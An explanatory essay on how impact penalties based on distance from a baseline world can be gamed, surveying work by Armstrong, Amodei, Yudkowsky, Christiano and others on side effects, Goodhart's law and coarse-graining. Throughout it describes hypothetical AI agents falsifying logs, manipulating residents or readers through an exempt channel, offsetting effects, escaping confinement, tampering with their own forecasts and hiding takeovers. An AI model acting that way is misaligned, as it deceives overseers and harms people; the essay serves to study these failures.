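# How impact measures based on distance from a baseline world can be gamed

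## What a baseline penalty is and how a measure gets gamed

An impact measure is a rule for limiting an artificial agent's side effects, meaning the changes it causes beyond those its task calls for. The designer picks a baseline world, usually the one that would have followed had the agent done nothing, and reduces the agent's reward according to how far the actual world departs from it. AI safety researchers have proposed such measures since about 2012, hoping to make agents cautious without first describing everything that people value. But distance from the baseline is only a proxy for harm. An agent can reduce the distance without reducing the harm, or even while increasing it, and the penalty gives it a reason to do so.

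### Why limit side effects in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can think of every such harm beforehand. Anything the reward leaves out has no value to the agent, so the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain on the task.

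Amodei and colleagues had two reasons for preferring a general remedy to a longer list of penalties for specific side effects. First, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one may work for the other. Second, people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a disruption is more likely to hurt than to help. Amodei and colleagues conceded that avoiding side effects is itself a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes.

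*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides a reward into two parts. One part concerns the task, and designers can usually anticipate what belongs in it. The other concerns how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. The paper describes a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of this second part.

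*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal argument, using a model in which resources are limited and the robot's objective includes only some of the attributes a person values. The paper proves that optimising any such fixed objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In its example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the objective includes, the system ends up destroying more value than it creates. The problem disappears if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, because any gain on the objective is then a gain for the person.

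This is probably the clearest argument for limiting impact, but it applies to an ideal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant would remain hard to implement robustly. In practice, designers can only penalize some measured distance, which is weaker than holding those attributes constant.

### The formula and its parts

Most proposals share a form that Lindner and colleagues wrote out in general terms:

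total reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline world

or, in symbols, R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b). Here s is the actual state of the world at some moment and b is the state of the baseline world at the same moment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number, and the weight λ fixes how many points of task reward one unit of deviation costs. The product of weight and deviation is the impact penalty.

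*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, divides the difficulties into a baseline problem, an impact measure problem and a world model problem. The baseline problem is how to choose b, which could be the world as it was when the agent was switched on, the world in which the agent never acted, or the world in which it stops acting from now on. Each choice encourages a different kind of misbehaviour.

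The impact measure problem is the problem of choosing the distance function d. Every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so raw physical distance is useless and somebody has to decide which differences count. Counting only large objects does not help. Naiff and Goel repeat Stuart Armstrong's argument that if an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, the planets' orbits may shift significantly within a billion years, and killing all humans would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. Lindner and colleagues give a more everyday example, a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for each unit of waste by mass. The AI will prefer a reaction that releases a little waste, most of it toxic, to one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. Adjusting the penalty's weight cannot fix this, because a high weight keeps the plant idle and a low one leaves the risk of toxic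 waste. The measure is value-laden, meaning that nobody can apply it sensibly without judging what is good or important.

The world model problem arises because both worlds in the formula are forecasts. The agent has to predict what would happen with its plan and without it, and once it acts, nobody can observe the baseline world. These forecasts are fragile because small actions can have large effects. Lifting a finger can alter the weather enough to change which children are conceived, so Naiff and Goel want the penalty to count only impact that the agent could predict. They also warn that an agent whose own model computes the penalty has an incentive to change that model until its plans look harmless. However, an agent that plans with a false model will also tend to do its task badly.

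The penalty's weight must be large enough to restrain the agent but not so large that the agent does nothing. The obvious way to find such a weight is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues point out that lowering it in fixed steps can turn an idle agent directly into an unsafe one. Naiff and Goel add that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its overseers do not, in which case they may not notice that the weight has fallen below the safe range.

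### An invented example: the town pump

Suppose a town has a noisy water pump and an AI earns 100 points for repairing it. To keep side effects small, the designers forecast how many complaints the town hall would log in a month if the AI did nothing, then deduct 1 point for each complaint above or below that number. The forecast is 60. If the AI simply repairs the pump, the noise drops and the town hall logs 40 fewer complaints than forecast, so the AI loses 40 points for the repair's intended effect and scores 60.

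The AI can score higher by repairing the pump and then bringing the count back up to 60. Suppose it has three ways to raise the count, each of which lowers its score by 5 points. It can send night deliveries down another street, causing 40 new complaints there. It can enter 40 false complaints in the log. Or it can persuade residents that the pump is still a nuisance, so they keep complaining as before.

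| Plan | Complaints logged | Penalty | Extra cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest repair | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Repair, then cause 40 complaints elsewhere | 60 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Repair, then falsify 40 log entries | 60 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Repair, then persuade residents to keep complaining | 60 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

A heavier penalty strengthens the incentive to game the measure. With a weight of λ points per complaint, the honest repair scores 100 − 40λ while each of the tricks still scores 95, so the tricks score higher once λ exceeds one eighth. Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 lowers the honest repair's score from 60 to 20 and doesn't change the tricks' scores. The designers could instead penalize only increases in complaints, and the honest repair would then score the full 100. But they can do this only because they already know that fewer complaints are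 good here. If complaints fell because residents had become afraid to complain, the same rule would not penalize that harm.

The three tricks act on the world, the record and the people respectively, and they call for different defences. The designers can counter the new complaints elsewhere by refining the deviation measure to count street by street, and the false entries by sending an auditor to compare the log with what residents remember. Neither defence works against the persuasion, because real residents of the right street made the complaints and the log is accurate. To object, the designers would have to say which ways of influencing people are illegitimate, and manipulation has proved hard to define.

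Naiff and Goel also describe the last two routes in their review. They note that a model trained to pass a low-impact check may learn to manipulate the check, and that an agent whose penalty limits its own power could convince a human to do what it wants.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 work on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart described the general pattern that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the saying, all of which are relevant to an impact penalty.

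*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, then picking the highest scores also picks large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. With an impact penalty, the plan with the lowest predicted deviation will tend to be one whose deviation the model has underestimated. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

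In the *extremal* variant, optimisation leads to cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. Designers will judge a deviation measure by ordinary plans, where small deviation and small harm go together. A plan that completes a large task with almost no measured deviation is far from ordinary, so its low score may not mean little harm.

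*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening on the system. A teacher who changes the grades raises the measure without anyone learning more, and the false entries in the pump log work the same way. An agent can game an impact penalty like this whenever it can change the measured variable directly without reducing the harm.

The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly apocryphal) story of the British authorities in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Under an impact penalty, the AI is in the breeders' position. It looks for a cause that the designers assumed would stay constant, such as the route of the night deliveries or the opinions of residents, and changes it. Whether a trick counts as causal or adversarial depends on whether the AI is seen as the designers' tool or as a separate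 party, and the pump example fits either reading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not measure the adversarial variant because the models of the time were too weak for it, and cautioned that its results might not hold for models that were strong enough.

### When optimising a proxy stops helping and when it does harm

Goodhart's law is a tendency with many exceptions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect rewards in many different small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Later work has tried to explain why this happens in some cases and not others.

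El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote the measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and studied how keeping only the options with the highest M affects the goal. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the effect depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how often it takes extreme values. If both goal and discrepancy are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options fades extremely slowly. With a bounded goal and an exponentially distributed discrepancy, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level, so further optimisation neither helps nor harms it. They call this weak Goodhart. With a bounded goal and a discrepancy that follows a power law, where extreme values are much more common, the correlation turns negative and the goal declines, which they call strong Goodhart.

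The reversal happens because, under a power law, an error known to be above some minimum is likely to exceed it by more when that minimum is larger. An option with a poor goal value needs a large error to pass the selection threshold, so it tends to overshoot the threshold by more than a good option does. Poor options therefore get a disproportionate share of the highest scores.

Even a strong correlation between measure and goal offers limited protection. As a rule of thumb for thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than about the top half when the correlation is 0.9. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the tail can depend on the goal, the outcome can be infinitely bad.

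For an impact penalty, it is doubtful that the discrepancy between measure and goal is independent of the goal, since a capable agent looks for plans that deviate little from the baseline but still cause harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that when goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the measure loses its correlation with the goal but the goal keeps rising, a case they call benign. They also constructed an example in which a heavy-tailed discrepancy tends to be large when the goal is small. In this example, optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is thinner, so the outcome does not depend on the thickness of the tail alone.

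Two other papers study a penalty for distance from a base policy, an existing way of behaving that designers regard as acceptable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the penalty commonly used in training language models on human feedback, which is based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They proved that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and being no more useful. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very rarely produces an output with an enormous, mistaken reward. If an output with error t occurs about c/t of the time, it adds roughly c to the average reward, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility,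 relaxing the penalty can bring unlimited utility instead. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, although they doubted that the errors were independent.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, got a more hopeful result with a different distance. They compared how often two policies visit each situation, rather than which actions they choose, and used the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare event common. If the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, penalizing this distance guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in training on human feedback, it did better than the usual penalty on actions. The choice of distance can therefore matter a great deal, but the guarantee deals with errors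 in the task reward and takes the distance as given. It doesn't cover the pump example, where the task reward is fine and the AI games the distance.

The most general of these results comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes will bring about catastrophe, unless the designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because serious damage takes skill, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. The result also applies to a penalty that scores outcomes by a fixed rule. It leaves open the case of a penalty that relies on a forecast of the world without the AI, because the proof assumes that, once the designer's preferences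 are given, the score carries no further information about how the environment works, and such a forecast does carry some.

A measure can be gamed even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has already shown. They compared 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure that correctly represented the user's original taste but underestimated how easily that taste would shift. The measure still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that was best for the user scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal.

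## Comparing the world with and without the AI, 2012 to 2017

*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, was one of the earliest attempts to express low impact as a number. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from the idea that the goals of a powerful, unrestrained AI are the most important fact about the future. If the AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, it makes no difference who wins the next election. But if an AI has low impact, its goals should be a minor fact, and the world should look much the same with or without it.

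To compare the worlds with and without it, the AI needs a specific way in which it could fail to exist. In Armstrong's set-up, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code for a second AI, the "disciple", which will make paperclips. The code travels down a wire, and a random event has a small chance of erasing it on the way. The master forecasts the future with and without the code arriving, and the penalty depends on the difference. The future in which the code is erased is an inaction baseline, meaning the world as it would be had the agent done nothing from the start. The random event makes that baseline physically possible, so the master only has to forecast what follows from a failed transmission.

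The task reward is capped, so the disciple earns points for paperclips up to the thousandth and nothing after that. Seizing the world's factories would add very little to the reward, perhaps by making it more certain that the thousand paperclips exist, so even a small penalty should outweigh the gain. Armstrong also set aside people's reaction to the first successful low-impact AI, a large difference between the two cases that he thought would matter less once such AIs were common.

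### Grouping worlds by a long list of variables

The obvious penalty, which adds up the absolute differences between the two forecasts' probabilities for every possible world, can't restrain the disciple because it never changes. A fully described world either contains the disciple or does not, so its probability is practically zero in one of the two forecasts. The differences therefore add up to 2, the largest possible total, whether the disciple makes a few paperclips or conquers the planet.

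Armstrong's fix was coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of variables. He suggested listing millions, including every country's GDP, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, the ticket prices of travelling circuses and the pesticides used on strawberries. Worlds with and without the disciple can then fall into the same group, or cell, and the AI can compare each cell's probability in the two forecasts.

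*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015; published online in 2017) developed the idea and proposed comparing the two worlds on up to billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Few people care about these quantities for their own sake, but the hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. The list has to leave out anything too closely tied to the AI. The AI's own electricity use would immediately reveal whether it was running, but the whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

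Armstrong conceded from the start that this was not foolproof. The disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while GDP and the other listed quantities hardly changed. He thought it more plausible that the disciple would leave unchanged only the instruments that report those quantities to the AI, much as the AI in the pump example falsified the complaints log. He also saw that a list might group together worlds that people consider very different, or separate worlds that people consider the same.

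One commenter warned that the scheme invited Goodhart's law, because it set rules that the disciple would have a reason to subvert. Others objected that controlling the indicators of a quantity is different from controlling the quantity itself. An AI with the goal of keeping the iron content of the atmosphere constant might tamper with the sensor or alter its own belief about the reading. Armstrong answered that physical quantities are at least much easier to define than human values, and that a rough definition would be enough if it captured something a badly behaved AI would disturb. He was sure he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but he wouldn't know where to begin with a few million varied constraints.

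That may not be very reassuring, since the AI would be doing the searching, not Armstrong. A commenter made this point by quoting the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare, who contrasted designs so simple that they obviously have no deficiencies with designs so complicated that they have no obvious ones. The commenter imagined people building such a network of constraints and a much cleverer person looking for a way through. He guessed that each attempt would have about a 1% chance of success, and that with an attempt every few days the searcher would succeed within a year. Whatever the true figures, repeated attempts would improve the searcher's chances.

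The paper is less cautious about instruments than the post is. Armstrong and Levinstein say that a variable need not be precisely defined, and that the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could just be the signal on a specified wire. If the exchange no longer existed, the wire would carry something else, and the world would fall into a different cell. Defining variables by their instruments makes the list easier to write, but an AI that keeps the expected signal on the wire can close the exchange without moving the world to a different cell.

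### Butterfly effects and the AI's forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who founded LessWrong, objected that the penalty would make an AI more active. Switching even a few transistors can eventually alter the weather, and with it many other things on the list. Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel these butterfly effects and return the world to the course it would otherwise have taken. He thought a huge penalty function over the whole world would lead an AI to "exert lots and lots of power".

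His example was an AI that answers questions. A researcher asks whether a certain program will ever halt, and the AI answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the researcher sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane, doing more damage than it would have done without the penalty. This is offsetting, in which an agent cancels the consequences of its actions to bring the world back towards the baseline.

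The researcher Paul Christiano replied that the penalty compares forecasts, and that no realistic AI could forecast such a hurricane. He suggested imagining that the weather depends on whether an odd or even number of a million small events occur. Changing any one event changes the outcome, but knowing about that one event does not help forecast the outcome without good information about nearly all the others. If the other events are independent and event i has probability pᵢ, then changing one more event shifts the forecast probability of a hurricane by the product of |1 − 2pᵢ| over all the others. With 100 other events, each predictable with 99% confidence, the shift is about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 such events, it is less than 2 in a billion.

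This defence works only if the AI makes each forecast separately and then subtracts one from the other, as in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. An AI may know that its action will change where next year's hurricanes strike without knowing which regions they will hit. Each region then has the same probability of a hurricane in both forecasts, so the difference is zero. If the AI instead estimated how much two actual histories would differ, it would expect a large difference and might try to prevent it.

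Armstrong and Levinstein kept this approach. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. The effect is large, but the paper does not count it as high impact because nobody could have predicted it. They regard the AI's limited foresight as helpful here because it separates accidental effects from planned ones. But it also means an AI could lower its penalty by not working out where a plan will lead.

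The harder objection concerned effects that an AI can forecast. A commenter called wedrifid changed the example so that a proof that the program halts also proves a theorem, which leads to an advance in applied physics and then to a new energy technology. An AI that understood people and economies could foresee large changes whatever it answered. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would show the researchers that the answer was important. Yudkowsky added a case in which the answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI then does everything it can to reunite them.

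Another participant answered that outputting nothing, at least, was safe. The baseline was the case in which a random event replaced the AI's output with nothing, so if the AI chose to output nothing, the researchers would react as they would have in the baseline. Christiano similarly pointed out that if the task is worth at most 1 point, an AI that can always do nothing will never accept a penalty greater than 1. The designers therefore need a penalty that is greater than 1 for the nanotechnology but less than the task's value for some useful plan.

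Christiano's version of such a penalty would cover only the next hour, and only the world outside the insulated box that held the AI. After thirty minutes the operators would shred everything in the box except one stored answer, which they would read after the hour was up. Yudkowsky asked whether this amounted to an AI that cared only about the next hour, had a short output and was then destroyed, in which case none of the safety came from measuring impact. Christiano agreed that it was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box. He doubted that anyone could define low impact in a way that let an AI perform general tasks.

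Christiano seems to have been right about the weather. But researchers' reactions to an answer don't depend on a million independent random events, and a capable AI may forecast them quite well. Such an AI has a reason to manage those reactions, a problem studied in later work on stasis incentives.

Armstrong accepted that an AI might use nanotechnology to cancel its effects if none of the listed variables detected the nanotechnology and the penalty averaged the deviations. He therefore wanted the penalty to use the largest deviation in any variable at any moment, so that an AI could not avoid it by seizing the world and undoing the changes afterwards, or by keeping most variables normal. His ideal variables would be unpredictable after small disturbances but predictable after large ones, so that a takeover could be distinguished from the noise created by harmless actions. He worried most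 that there might be too few such variables to cover every kind of misbehaviour.

Taking the maximum stops the AI from hiding one large change among many small ones, but it doesn't penalize additional changes that are no larger than the largest. If the AI's task unavoidably causes a deviation of 0.3 at some point, the AI can cause any number of deviations of up to 0.3 at other times without increasing the penalty.

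### Whether each added variable makes evasion harder

Armstrong and Levinstein turned coarse-graining into a formula. Let v be a complete set of values for the listed variables, which picks out one cell. In words instead of the paper's symbols, the deviation measure is

deviation = the maximum, over all v, of |P(v if the AI is on) − P(v if the AI is off)|

In this setup, a signal sent through an unstable gas switches the AI on. The signal has a tiny chance of failing, and "off" means the case where it fails. The AI sits in a sealed room, which is meant to hide whether it is on rather than to confine it, so that its mere existence changes nothing outside.

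Armstrong and Levinstein argue that adding variables should make evasion harder fairly rapidly, because the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once. This is right if the AI has to bring the deviation to exactly zero, since each new variable adds another forecast that must match. But the AI weighs the penalty against the task reward, so it can accept some deviation. The size of the deviation therefore matters, and with this formula new variables can make it smaller.

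Suppose a list has one entry, whether a town's power station will be supplying the town next month. The probability is 90% if the AI is off and 10% if it is on, because it plans to seize the station for its own use. The deviation is 0.8. If the list also includes ten variables unrelated to the station, each equally likely to be high or low whatever the AI does, every cell splits into 1,024 smaller cells, and the largest difference in probability for any one of them falls to 0.8 divided by 1,024.

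| Unpredictable variables added | Largest difference in a single cell | Half the sum of differences over all cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.00078 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.00000076 | 0.8 |

If seizing the station earns 100 points and the weight is 1,000 points per unit of deviation, the penalty is 800 with the short list and less than 1 with the longer one. The AI therefore leaves the station alone with the short list but seizes it with the longer one, even though the longer list includes every variable in the short one. Variables that the AI can predict exactly would not have this effect, but Armstrong had asked for chaotic ones. Billions of them would reduce the penalty for almost any action to nearly zero.

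The designers could raise the weight to compensate, but they would have to know by how much. A better repair is to use the sum of the differences, as in the last column of the table. The paper allows for "softer" alternatives to the maximum, and the sum can never fall when the list grows. But half the sum cannot exceed 1, and a plan that is certain to change one predictable entry reaches that limit, as does a plan that changes all of them. Many small effects can also bring half the sum close to 1. If the list contains a billion independent variables that behave like fair coins, and the AI shifts each probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, half the sum exceeds 0.99.

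When the list of variables is long, taking the maximum difference as the penalty can mean that conquest adds little to it, while taking the sum can penalize a minor useful task as heavily as conquest. Only a list in which every variable is insensitive to small disturbances but sensitive to large ones would avoid both problems. Adding variables doesn't make up for choosing them badly, and even a thousand more help little if the AI can falsify them all through the same computer network.

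No list of variables can constrain an AI that already controls the world. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could set every variable to whatever value it liked, and they say coarse-graining is meant to catch the AI before it begins sweeping changes. The formula can do this only if the list includes values at many separate times. If it includes only the final values, the AI can take control and restore those values later.

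### Measures that don't need a list

The paper proposes three other deviation measures. One measures how important it is to know whether the AI was on. It uses a large collection of utility functions, which are rules that score possible worlds, and a large set of facts that could hold whether or not the AI is on. The AI calculates how much each expected score would change if somebody who knew some of those facts also learned that the AI was on. The deviation is the largest change for any utility function and any selection of facts. If no reasonable set of values gives anyone a reason to care whether the AI was on, its impact is low.

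How well this measure works depends on the collection of utility functions, and the paper suggests that the AI or another superintelligence could select functions likely to include what people actually value. That brings back much of the problem that impact measures were meant to avoid, and it lets the AI help choose the standard by which it will be judged. The measure also uses only averages, so an AI could gamble with everyone's future, with equal chances of a great gain and an equally great loss, and the expected score would not change. Checking many selections of facts would expose the gamble if it depended on something like tomorrow's weather, but not if it depended on a random number generated inside the AI, because no fact about that number could hold with the AI off.

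*The mathematics of reduced impact* contains a variation that may be harder to fool. It measures whether the AI changes the relative importance of other facts, rather than how important the AI itself is. Without the AI, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated combination of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If an AI means to seize power this year, the order is reversed. To evade this test, the AI would have to take over using only facts that would be important anyway, and in the right proportions. Armstrong thought this would be extremely hard even for a superintelligence, but he had no clear way to measure importance, and the 2015 paper mentions the idea only in passing.

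Another measure treats low impact as being undetectable. If somebody lived in nineteenth-century London and no evidence now remains of whether they existed, they probably had very little impact. An earlier version, by Armstrong (2013), in *Reduced impact AI*, applies this to a slice of the future 50 years away. The AI estimates what an idealised version of itself, with almost unlimited time and memory, would conclude from slightly blurred data about every particle in that slice. The penalty is the expected value of

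P(the data if the AI was on) / P(the data if the AI was off)

A ratio close to 1 means the data contain little evidence either way. An hour after the AI starts, the operators overwrite its memory and disturb the room, so that the AI can avoid leaving a trace if it chooses.

A commenter replied that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong answered that it would then have to rebuild 49 years of art and engineering, create new people with false memories of a long history, and replace the light that had already left the solar system. He proposed using sharper data from distant regions to make this even harder, and he welcomed the idea of examining a long period instead of a single moment. The commenter then suggested that the AI might let the approaching comet in Armstrong's example break up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth from the rest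 of the universe, so that it would only have to restore the Earth.

Armstrong's argument is persuasive against a conquest that the AI has to hide afterwards, but weaker against harms that leave few traces. He mentioned that an AI under this penalty could make people's deaths more pleasant in undetectable ways. By the same reasoning, it could make them more painful.

Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an ideal examiner with all the data might always detect the AI, however little it did. They proposed giving the examiner random portions of the data and measuring what proportion it needs before one hypothesis becomes ten times as well supported as the other. An AI that has reorganised the planet should be obvious from a tiny sample. But the paper's formula uses this proportion as the deviation that the AI tries to keep small, so as printed it rewards an AI for being easy to detect. They clearly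 intended the opposite, and using 1 minus the proportion would correct the formula.

The most abstract measure compares only the shapes of the two forecasts, not what the worlds contain. Probability should be spread over many different worlds without a powerful AI, and concentrated on a few if an AI is forcing the world towards its goal. The designers could compare the forecasts' averages, variances and number of peaks. The usual KL divergence doesn't work because it is infinite when the AI is certainly on in one forecast and certainly off in the other. The paper suggests some bounded alternatives but leaves open whether they would work.

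An AI could game this measure by adding randomness. After taking control, it could use a random number generator to choose among a vast number of arrangements that all suited its goal equally well, which would spread the probability out again. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the general danger that an AI might produce a distribution that has the right shape but in practice describes a world optimised for its goal.

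### The exempt output channel

A strict penalty on impact would also rule out much of the good an AI could do. If an AI answers even one question well, people will report it, discuss it and build more AIs, so there may be no penalty weight that permits a useful answer but forbids a dangerous one. Armstrong proposed exempting one route of influence from the penalty. In an example from *Reduced impact AI*, a comet is heading for the Earth and people have built a giant laser on the Moon but can't aim it. The AI should supply the coordinates, have no other effect and then turn itself off.

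The exemption works by including the AI's message in both forecasts. If the AI is off, random fluctuations in a gas type out a message instead. The AI then compares the future in which it sent these coordinates with the future in which the gas happened to type the same ones. The comet is destroyed in both, so the AI isn't penalized for saving the planet. If the AI also sends out robots to take over the Earth, the two futures differ and the penalty applies.

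The gas is extremely unlikely to type anything useful. Daniel Dewey, another researcher, pointed out that anyone who saw a sensible message with the AI supposedly off would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned it on. Armstrong therefore specified that the gas must have produced the message. A commenter thought this might not be enough, because the chance of the gas typing a given 100-byte message is about 1 in 10²⁴¹. Almost any strange explanation is more likely, including that aliens manipulated the gas or that the world is a simulation. An AI that minimised its impact on such a world might behave badly in the real one. The commenter suggested keeping messages extremely short, or splitting a long answer into separate one-bit questions.

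Even if the forecasts are sound, the penalty does not limit how the message affects its readers. Suppose the AI writes a letter so persuasive that its readers hand over control of the power grid. They would have done the same if the gas had typed it, so the deviation is zero. In the pump example, the AI could talk residents into complaining without incurring any penalty, if it used the exempt channel. Armstrong agreed that the channel was intrinsically unsafe, and claimed only that it would be the one unsafe part of the system. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise state that their method confines the risk to the message but does not make the message safe.

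Limiting the AI to giving coordinates helps, but a commenter noted that it could choose coordinates that shrank the comet and sent the remainder into a city. The dust cloud described earlier would also result from where the laser was aimed. Because the message is exempt, the AI could use it to hide things that are not exempt.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer a more restrictive arrangement for tasks that could succeed without the AI. Suppose its owners want it to pick the best of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random choice replaces its own. When the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good, and the penalty compares only the futures in which they make that announcement. The world after the AI's advice must then resemble one in which a random pick happened to win, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 but is otherwise ordinary. The AI makes that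 outcome more likely without otherwise changing it. If the AI instead tricked the owners into announcing a success, the world would differ from one in which they had really picked the winner, but the AI would be penalized only if the deviation measure detected the difference. The method is of little use for tasks that people could never accomplish by luck.

### Sharing a task between two low-impact AIs

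Another way to get a large effect from AIs that each have a small one is to divide a task between them. *High impact from low impact* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of two AIs aiming a laser at an asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assumes that the other's signal will fail. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and concludes that giving the correct coordinate will have little impact. Both give the correct coordinate, and the laser destroys the asteroid.

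Each AI limits its impact only in the imagined case where the other is off, but both are running, so the penalty does not cover what actually happens. Armstrong and Levinstein make each AI indifferent, or nearly so, to how the world turns out when the other is on, and the plan's safety depends on neither having any reason to prepare for that case. If the AIs are robots that can meet, each will see that its assumption that the other is off is false and start looking for complicated explanations, and its behaviour will then be hard to predict. An AI might also build a subagent, another system to act in its place, that behaves well if the assumption holds and dangerously if it does not.

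When Armstrong (2017) announced the paper in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned the laser example. If the designers have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a system that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics, the "correct" coordinate may achieve its result through a mechanism nobody intended. Either way, the pair of low-impact AIs is less useful than it first appears.

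Many AIs could each stay within their limits and together have a large impact that none of them is penalized for. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch. They would prefer a proof that no problems remain, because people stop patching when they run out of objections, and the design may still be unsafe at that point.

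### An agent that alters its own estimates

All these measures rely on the AI's own forecasts, so each is open to the tampering Naiff and Goel warned of. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the reply that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions had low impact too, because a careless successor would count as a large impact. They did not find this fully reassuring.

If the programmers define the penalty as the output of a particular piece of hardware, the AI can change the hardware. They can avoid this by defining the penalty as an abstract mathematical procedure, since tampering with the hardware would not change what the penalty is. But the procedure still needs data, which other software has to select and prepare. The AI could alter that software and get a forecast of little impact without changing the calculation itself.

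An agent that wants a certain state of the world usually has a reason to keep that goal, because it would be less likely to bring that state about if its goals changed. The impact penalty is different because it scores the AI's own forecasts rather than the world. Armstrong and Levinstein expected such goals to be unstable, meaning that an agent able to rewrite itself would try to replace them. They did not yet know what it would replace them with.

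## Staying near the baseline by controlling people and surroundings, 2015 to 2017

Many objections to Armstrong's proposals concerned a badly chosen list of variables or an unreliable forecast. Yudkowsky later assumed that the designers already had an ideal way to measure the distance between two worlds, and argued that an agent trying to keep this distance small would still have reasons to hide its successes, kill people and alter its programmers' minds. The argument appears in *Low impact*, an undated article on Arbital, a website project that ended in 2017 according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

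The article is about an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users and has no long-term plans of its own. Yudkowsky's usual example is an instruction to paint every car on Earth pink. The AI might do this with self-replicating nanomachines that keep multiplying after the last car is pink. Yudkowsky hoped that "large effect" would be a much simpler concept than "bad effect", so that an AI could learn it from a manageable amount of training instead of being trained on a list of bad effects.

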